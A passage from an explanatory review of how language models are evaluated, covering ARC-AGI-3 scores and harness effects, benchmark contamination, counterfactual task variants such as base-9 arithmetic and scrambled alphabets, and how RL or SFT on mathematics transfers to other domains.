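for that level, with a small allowance for beating the person. Twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and later levels count for more. The foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number, so a model that finishes a level at all gets roughly 4% for it. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the foundation's revised figures. It cannot have finished more than about an eighth of the levels, weighted by their importance, because even the slowest permitted finishes would have earned it more.

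The table shows how quickly scores rose. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the ARC-AGI-2 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a little-known technology site's short report on results that the ARC Prize Foundation published that month.

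| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness (%) | ARC-AGI-3, provider's features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0 | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.2 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
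| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 70.3 | 100 |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 81.2 | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2. So a model can be very good at inferring a rule from examples and still fail when it has to find the examples itself. The test conditions also held Sol back, so the gap between its scores may not be entirely due to ability.

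### What the harness adds

On the standard harness, a model can carry notes from one turn to the next, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The provider's version keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that these two changes had a large effect on Sol. With them, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard harness.

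Astra's results support the same conclusion. With the provider's features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including off. On the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the low setting and, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning off. Keeping its earlier reasoning therefore mattered more than reasoning at length before each move. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games, but on the standard harness it often failed to write down what it would need later.

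The right number depends on the comparison. A model that keeps its reasoning is more comparable to the people who played these games, because they remembered their earlier moves. The Decoder reported in July that Chollet accepts such settings if they are general-purpose, available to every customer and clearly disclosed. OpenAI says the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, or one model with its predecessor. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness, and many news stories repeated the two figures. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that its own earlier coverage had missed this. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large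 increase.

When a harness is built for particular games, its designers may have worked out part of the solution for the model. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game it scored 0% either way. So a good strategy from people could transfer to some games and be useless in others. The foundation doesn't report scores on the public games as official results, and its own demonstration program gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of up to 100% on the public games, but these are no evidence of how a system would do on unfamiliar ones.

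### What practice adds

Keeping puzzles private stops a model from memorising the answers, but its developer can still generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check and train on those. A new puzzle may then be little more than another example of a task the model has practised many times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not.

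A line in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think shows that the model had learned about ARC in training. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model referred to green for 3 and magenta for 6, which is the code ARC uses. This doesn't show that practice produced Gemini's score, since thousands of web pages discuss ARC and its colours, and a model could learn the code from them without practising on any generated puzzles.

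Small models provide better evidence that practice on ARC can be enough to do well on it. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC data. Its vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for the colours and four for structure, and each token comes with its position in the grid. The developers made more training puzzles by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and scaling the existing ones. When the model attempts a puzzle, it solves several altered versions, reverses the alterations and ranks the answers. Training and testing together took just over four hours on one graphics processor.

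The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 when allowed two answers per puzzle. Its training included the example pairs from those puzzles, though not the test answers, so it had already trained on examples of each rule it was tested on. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17%. Combining eight such models raised the scores to about 80% and 22%. These are the company's own figures, and the 76% isn't strictly comparable with the foundation's official scores for commercial models, which use private puzzles.

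Other small models show a similar drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that a transformer trained for an hour and a half scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, which starts from random weights and learns from a single puzzle, scored 20% to 34% on the first and about 4% on the second. Small models may be improving, however. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest.

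Cognizant's model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 but cannot read a sentence, so that score is compatible with having no ability outside coloured grids. A large language model may get its score in a different way. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only five percentage points between the two versions (97.5% against 92.5%), while Cognizant's model lost about 59. A model with more general ability would probably show a small drop, but so would one whose developer had generated many practice puzzles for both versions.

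By Chollet's definition, the small models may even count as more intelligent than the large ones, because they reach a fair level of skill from roughly a thousand puzzles, whereas a large model is trained on a good part of the web. However, the small models' designers built in a lot of prior knowledge, such as the fact that a rotated puzzle follows the same rule.

Specialised contest entries have also scored highly. In the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24% for the best entry a year earlier. It used open-source models and had no internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness, although entrants could design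 their software for these games and the contest uses a separate private set.

The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. But the score counts only the actions a model takes during the test, not how many similar games it played in training, which Chollet's formula would count as experience. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how efficiently they learn.

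### Two readings of Astra's result

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back and say artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a "step-function change", but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Its main reason is that the test is narrow. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person, and the 55 small games on which it tested Astra cover very few skills.

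The two organisations largely agree about what happened in the test. With the provider's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public who played the games. Astra also kept compact notes on how the objects worked, such as an ordered plan to extend one coloured mechanism and retract another, which suggests that it had worked out the rules and was not just trying moves. The foundation says in its analysis that it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, even after models could finish the games.

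The test counts moves in the game but not the thinking between them, so taking fewer actions does not mean using less effort. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, which made them about 25 times cheaper.

The result is harder to reconcile with what the foundation wrote in the spring. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well only where training has covered the domain and provided a way to check answers, and that efficient adaptation to new domains was still far off. Within six months, Astra was beating most people at games that were supposed to be new to it. The argument may have been wrong, or may have stopped being right. Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained Astra on many games of this sort, in which case they were no longer a new domain. OpenAI's statement about not targeting ARC-AGI-3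 concerns only the harness settings, and the public summary of Astra's training data is too vague to settle the question. Astra is very unlikely to have memorised the private games themselves. They pass through the developer's servers whenever the foundation tests a model, but the foundation considers the risk of a leak small.

According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a new idea and cannot be solved by applying known ones.

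## Tests that change a familiar task

Researchers can't easily show that a game or puzzle is new to a model whose training data is secret. They can avoid part of this problem by taking a task the model has certainly practised, such as adding two numbers, and changing its surface details, rules or length while keeping the reasoning it needs. They then compare the model's scores on the two versions. A model that learned a general procedure should do about equally well on both, while one that memorised answers, or learned a procedure that works only in the usual case, should do worse on the changed version.

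A model's score may also drop because the new version is harder or because the researchers built it badly. For example, MGSM consists of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, and models score differently depending on the language. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of this gap to flaws in the translations and in the way software extracts the answers. A score that doesn't drop isn't conclusive either, because the training data may contain the new version too.

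### Familiar tasks with new rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks, including two-digit addition. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the answer is 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. The procedure is the same in both bases, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 98% of the sums right in base 10 and 39% in base 9.

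Wu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 understood the changed rule by asking easier questions that depend on it, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of these correctly, so misunderstanding the instruction probably explains only a small part of the drop. The table gives GPT-4's results on six of the tasks.

| Task | Change | Usual version (%) | Changed version (%) | Check question (%) |
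|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting what a program prints | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
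| Naming a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

In chess, guessing gets 50%, so GPT-4 performed close to chance once the pieces' starting positions changed. On most other tasks it stayed well above chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model may rely on both reasoning and reciting for the same task.

In arithmetic, accuracy seems to depend more on how often a base appears in training text than on how close it is to base 10. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 (60%) and 16 (74%), which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. PaLM-2, a Google model, even placed objects on a map more accurately with north and south swapped (95%) than in the normal arrangement (84%). Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because some plotting software has an upside-down vertical axis.

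With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's addition score rose from 39% to 88% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. Much of the original drop from base 10 to base 9 therefore came from giving GPT-4 only an instruction. Even with the examples, its base-9 score was about 12 points below its base-10 score.

The two versions of a task are also never exactly equal in difficulty. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. A musician may recall a melody in its usual key and then transpose the note, which adds a step. Grading can also add to the drop. One sum in the base-7 tests of *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has the answer 14. A model that answers 11, the same number in base 10, has added correctly but gets no credit.

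Nobody appears to have rerun the full set of 11 tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, but newer tests with a similar design still find gaps. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) puts false values into a database but keeps the questions and the steps needed to answer them. For example, a question might ask which river flows through the capital of France when the table gives the capital as Lyon. GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing when it only had to read one cell. It lost 10 points at the next level of difficulty, where questions require combining tables or longer reasoning, and 19 points at the hardest level. The original questions were just as long, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The model probably reverts to facts it learned in training when a question takes several steps. Stronger models did better but still showed a gap. In arithmetic, *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* reports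 that models calculate better when numbers appear in common scripts and formats than in rare ones.

### Common answers and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better on common tasks and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, because they are trained to predict text. They expected the answer's likelihood to matter even when the task has a fixed procedure in which it should play no part.

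One task used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

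McCoy and colleagues then kept the task the same and varied only how likely the answer was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. This comparison is cleaner than one that changes the rule, because the procedure is identical and no step gets harder. But a person would probably also make fewer mistakes with a sensible message, since the context helps reveal errors.

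A year later, the same team tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on some of the tasks, and the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). The model scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, though it needed far more tokens for the second version. Some of the gap returned on harder tests. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was much better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

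The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. Training in reasoning therefore seems to have helped much more with rare tasks than with unlikely answers. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect could arise when the model writes text, when it chooses between lines of thought, or both.

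*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports an example from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. R1 decoded a message correctly, although its output repeatedly expressed doubt about the answer because the result did not make sense in English. When it had to encode a text with a shift of 3, it wrote out correct intermediate steps but gave the wrong final answer. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but this kind of error would be expected if unlikely text is hard to produce.

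### Rewritten school mathematics

In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that became a standard test for language models. Because the problems are public, a high score may partly come from memory. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, therefore had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from AI. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 in total when he sells them, so he has to make $4 on each share and sell it for $44.

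The team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, took more care than most to make the new set, GSM1k, as hard as the old one. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

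Some models did up to 8% worse on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Familiarity with GSM8K had inflated its score, but it could not have got most of the new answers from memory.

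Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure contamination directly. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they calculated

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

for the GSM8K test questions, where $x_i$ is a token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $c$ is the number of characters. Dividing by $c$ makes the figures comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

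That relationship is fairly weak. The Llemma models, for example, gave the test questions a high probability but had almost no drop. Their developers had published the training data and found only a few GSM8K problems in it. Another model, Math-Shepherd, had one of the largest drops although it gave the questions a relatively low probability. Its training used a second model that scored steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K solutions leaked through that second model. A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by collecting similar questions or by releasing whichever version scores best.

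So neither a high nor a low probability shows whether contamination raised a model's score. Developers can also search their training data for long word sequences from a test, but this misses reworded questions. Outsiders can compare a model's scores on the original wording and on a paraphrase, or on older and newer tests, as Li and Flanigan did, but they have to assume that the two sets are equally hard.

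For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues used a less laborious method, turning GSM8K problems into templates from which a program could produce many variants. In one problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, which comes to 624 pages a year. A template could have Maria write a 7-page letter to 6 friends instead, which comes to 4,368. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that 25 models consistently did worse on such variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

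The letters also show a weakness of the method, because the second problem has the same steps as the first but requires harder multiplication. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the numbers in the main GSM-Symbolic set tend to be larger than those in GSM8K, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed otherwise. When they retested 20 open-weight models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others, only 8 showed a statistically significant change. Those 8 failed in different ways. Some had trouble with the arithmetic, for instance, while others lost track of which value belonged to which quantity.

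This seriously weakens the claim that language models in general cannot reason, though the claim could still be true of the 8 models, and a change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Długosz and colleagues did not test closed commercial models, but the GSM1k results suggest that the best of these would have lost little accuracy even in 2024.

### Analogies in scrambled alphabets

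Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could solve a wide range of analogy problems without examples. In a typical letter problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen many such problems in training. *Response* (2023), a commentary on this work, therefore gave GPT-3 and people similar problems in an invented alphabet, some with steps of two letters instead of one. If the alphabet begins x, q, m, b, t, the same change turns "x q m b" into "x q m t".

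Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to this and another critique in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that the critics had misunderstood some of the original materials, and presented new evidence that language models can solve problems in scrambled alphabets. Later that year, Lewis and Mitchell tested people and three GPT models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). People still did well when the alphabet changed, but the GPT models' scores fell sharply. The models could generally give the next letter in an invented alphabet, so they had understood the basic instruction.

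Solving a problem in a scrambled alphabet requires noticing the relation (the last letter moves on by one) and looking up several positions in an unfamiliar order, so the drop in scores could reflect trouble with either. A model might notice the relation and still lose its place. Lewis and Mitchell's check doesn't rule this out, because it tests only one step at a time. Losing its place counts as a failure if the purpose is to find out whether a model can reliably solve unfamiliar problems, but it obscures the result if the purpose is to test whether the model can recognise an analogy. The models in Lewis and Mitchell's test, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also answered without the long chains of thought that help reasoning models keep track of such steps.

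Human scores are of limited help in interpreting these tests. The 2023 commentary uses them to check that the problems are valid, not as a standard GPT-3 has to meet. If people do as badly as the model in the new alphabet, the new problems are probably just harder. If only the model does worse, extra difficulty is a less convincing explanation, though still possible, because a step that is easy for people may be hard for a language model.

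People also do worse on unfamiliar versions, especially in a hurry. Most adults would add in base 9 slowly and make mistakes. Wu and colleagues expect that people would succeed with enough time to think and revise, but they tested no people. A fair comparison between people and models would need to account for effort as well as accuracy. The number of tokens a reasoning model uses is a rough measure of its effort. On the acronym task, o1-preview resembled a careful person in that it had nearly the same accuracy on the rare version but used many more tokens.

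### Puzzles that grow

Researchers can also make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models this way on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 8 take 255. The models had to write out every move. They solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of puzzles with 8 disks and none with 9.

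*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that this measures how well models write out long lists. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, too many to list within the models' output limits. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, Claude Opus 4, o3 and other models were nearly always right, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that answer length was a serious obstacle at that size. It is weaker evidence for the "intact reasoning" the *Comment* claims, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models may have recalled the program. The *Comment* also calls its tests preliminary.

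A second objection concerns the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. With three seats in the boat, no more than five pairs can cross, yet the Apple team counted models as failing on larger puzzles that have no solution. That was a mistake, but it doesn't explain the collapse, which had already happened with three pairs, when the solution takes only 11 moves.

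The *Comment* better explains that early failure by noting that a longer solution isn't necessarily a harder one. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move. Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks, has much shorter solutions, but each step allows many possible moves and the shortest solution is very hard to find. A model may therefore get through 100 moves of one puzzle and fail after a few moves of another.

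The Apple team responded to a related criticism, that models usually choose each token partly at random, so slips can compound over a long answer. When the team made R1 always choose the most probable token, it still failed, at 8 disks instead of 9. They conclude that random sampling is not the main cause. Their figures for Blocks World fit this less well, since R1 collapsed at 4 blocks without randomness but not until 30 with it. Removing randomness also doesn't remove errors, because if the model's most probable choice in some position is wrong, it will make that mistake every time.

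The problem size at which models fail also varies a lot between models. *CogniLoad* (2025) tested models on logic puzzles of adjustable length, written in ordinary language. An updated version of R1 solved 87% of puzzles at length 50, 56% at length 100 and 27% at length 250, while OpenAI's o3 solved 94% at length 100. A collapse at a particular size is therefore better evidence about the model tested than about a limit on all reasoning models.

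### Small models with known training data

All these tests use models whose training data the researchers did not control, so nobody can say exactly how much the changed tasks differed from that data. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small language models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned to apply operations step by step, such as moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet or shifting every letter one position along the string. Zhao and colleagues then changed the operations, the length of the strings or the format of the prompt. The models did very well on familiar kinds of problem but failed badly on many changed ones, sometimes after writing reasoning steps that looked plausible. A little further training on the new kind of problem largely fixed the failures.

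This is strong evidence that a model can learn to write out reasoning without learning a more general procedure. It is much weaker evidence that large models reason in the same way. The small models were trained on only a few operations, and the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues suggest that a network may need thousands of different tasks before it stops relying on the ones it trained on. A large language model's training data includes many ciphers, number systems and programming languages, so the model may have learned something they have in common. Training on two operations does little to encourage that.

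## What training on one domain does to others

Zhao and colleagues could largely fix their small models' failures with a little further training on the new kind of problem. Training on one kind of problem can also change how well a model does on others. Developers give language models a lot of RL on mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers, and then release them as general assistants. If practice in mathematics also improves planning and reading, developers can build a broadly capable model with less training. If it doesn't, they have to train on each domain separately, and the model may get worse at other tasks each time.

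To find out, researchers take a pretrained model, train it further on one domain, and test it on others before and after.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates written solutions, on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with RL did better when the rules or the look of the pictures changed, while models trained with SFT often did worse under the new rules than before training. SFT was still useful before RL because it taught the model to give its answers in a form that the RL algorithm could score.

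These tests changed the rules of a task the model had been trained on. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, published the same year, Huan, Li and colleagues trained models only on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. RL again transferred more widely than SFT and preserved more of the models' existing abilities. Huan and colleagues linked the difference to larger shifts in the SFT models' internal representations and outputs. This is plausible, because training a model on its own successful answers should change it less than training it to imitate someone else's.

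A study by He and colleagues found a similar difference with longer problems. They trained language models on data-structure tasks of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths of up to 30. For SFT, a program wrote out correct step-by-step solutions, which should have made the procedure easy to learn. The SFT model did well at the lengths it was trained on but much worse on longer problems, where the RL model did better.

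### New abilities or better odds

A higher score after RL may mean that a model has learned to do something new, or that it now does reliably what it previously did only occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers often use Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

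$$1 - (1 - p)^N,$$

and Pass@N is the average of this over the problems in the test.

Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves problem A 40% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Averaged over the two problems, Pass@1 rises from 20.5% to 45%, but Pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model is more likely to succeed in a single attempt, but it never solves B, which the base model would almost certainly solve at least once in 1,024 attempts.

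In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared RL-trained models with their base models. The RL models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given many. The researchers concluded that RL mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Soon afterwards, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that longer RL can do more. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed at on every attempt.

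The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. In principle, a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so the base model would produce any solution with enough attempts. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from one in a billion to one in two, you could call this reweighting, but it is a new ability for anyone who uses the model. Pass@N can only show whether the success rate was high enough to notice in $N$ attempts.

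### The same training for two models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined both transfer and Pass@N in two model families. They used RL to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues. In each of 200 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems and earned reward for correct final answers. The table gives some of the scores before and after training.

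| Test | Qwen before (%) | Qwen after (%) | Gemma before (%) | Gemma after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
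| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing the right requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the training raised one model's score and lowered the other's, although a few of these changes were smaller than a point. Qwen got better at planning and worse at calling tools, while Gemma did the reverse. Qwen's results would therefore have been a poor guide to whether Gemma would improve or get worse. Both models got worse at following instructions, spotting false statements and refusing harmful requests.

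Gemma had already been post-trained as an assistant, while Qwen had only been pretrained. The difference in their results may therefore be due as much to the stage of training as to the model family.

Learning the answer format probably explains some of Qwen's largest gains too. Qwen initially scored 11.8 on CoQA, well below GPT-2, a far less capable model, so it was more likely answering in the wrong form than misunderstanding the text. Much of its rise to 53.6 may have come from learning to give an answer and stop.

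Training on one domain can also lower a model's score on another by changing the form of its answers. In one ToolUse problem, a user asks for five facts about axolotls' physical characteristics. Before RL, Qwen wrote a single correct tool call. After RL, it wrote the same call, but instead of stopping there as the task required, it asked for the tool's output, made up further interaction and repeated the call, so the answer counted as wrong.

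Cheng and colleagues also trained both models with SFT on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen on ten. This agrees with the earlier finding that RL preserves more, but SFT did better than RL on some tests. On the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen reached 63.0% with SFT and 33.1% with RL. SFT also did better on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (56.1% against 47.3%), which were outside the training domain.

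Some of the apparent forgetting after SFT is almost certainly a failure to give answers the grader could use, rather than lost knowledge. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing should get roughly half right, yet both SFT models scored 0.0%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma lost more because the worked solutions came from a Qwen model and were further from Gemma's own way of solving problems.

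### Problems gained and lost

To measure Pass@N, Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to every problem in six tests. In one of them, BoxNet, a model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. The table shows the effects of RL on mathematics.

| Test and model | Pass@1 before (%) | Pass@1 after (%) | Pass@1024 before (%) | Pass@1024 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
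| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

The AIME results are weak evidence for either side of the dispute, though they seem to support both, because each competition has only 30 problems. Qwen's fall from 90.0% to 83.3% comes from two problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model had solved one three times and the other once. Qwen's rise on the following year's competition also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

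GPQA Diamond has a different weakness. Its questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer about 99% of the time. The Qwen base model's perfect Pass@1024 on this test is therefore almost no evidence of scientific knowledge. Cheng and colleagues also cite work in which such comparisons changed when the researchers graded the reasoning as well as the final answer.

BoxNet provides better evidence that RL can widen what a model solves, though it has only 100 problems. In one, three boxes must reach their targets, and the blue one must first move to a neighbouring square. Before RL, Gemma failed this problem in all 1,024 attempts, so its success rate was very probably below 0.3%. After RL, it solved the problem 749 times. The RL training used only mathematics, so this was also transfer to a different kind of task. But Gemma became less reliable on the 16 problems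 it could already solve, which is why its Pass@1 fell.

RL can also make a model lose a solution that worked. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems. Its Pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but its Pass@1024 fell from 63.1% to 60.5%. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first. After RL, every program it wrote was too slow. The fall from 37% to zero is too large to be explained by unlucky sampling, and it happened in programming, the domain of the added problems.

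Changes in how the model solves problems may explain both the gains and the losses. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before mathematics RL and another 16 after it. They then used a language model to classify the method in each answer. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

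RL did not necessarily create those methods. A method that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has about a 44% chance of being missing from a sample of 16, so a second batch from the base model would also contain some methods missing from the first.

### A formula for which strategies survive

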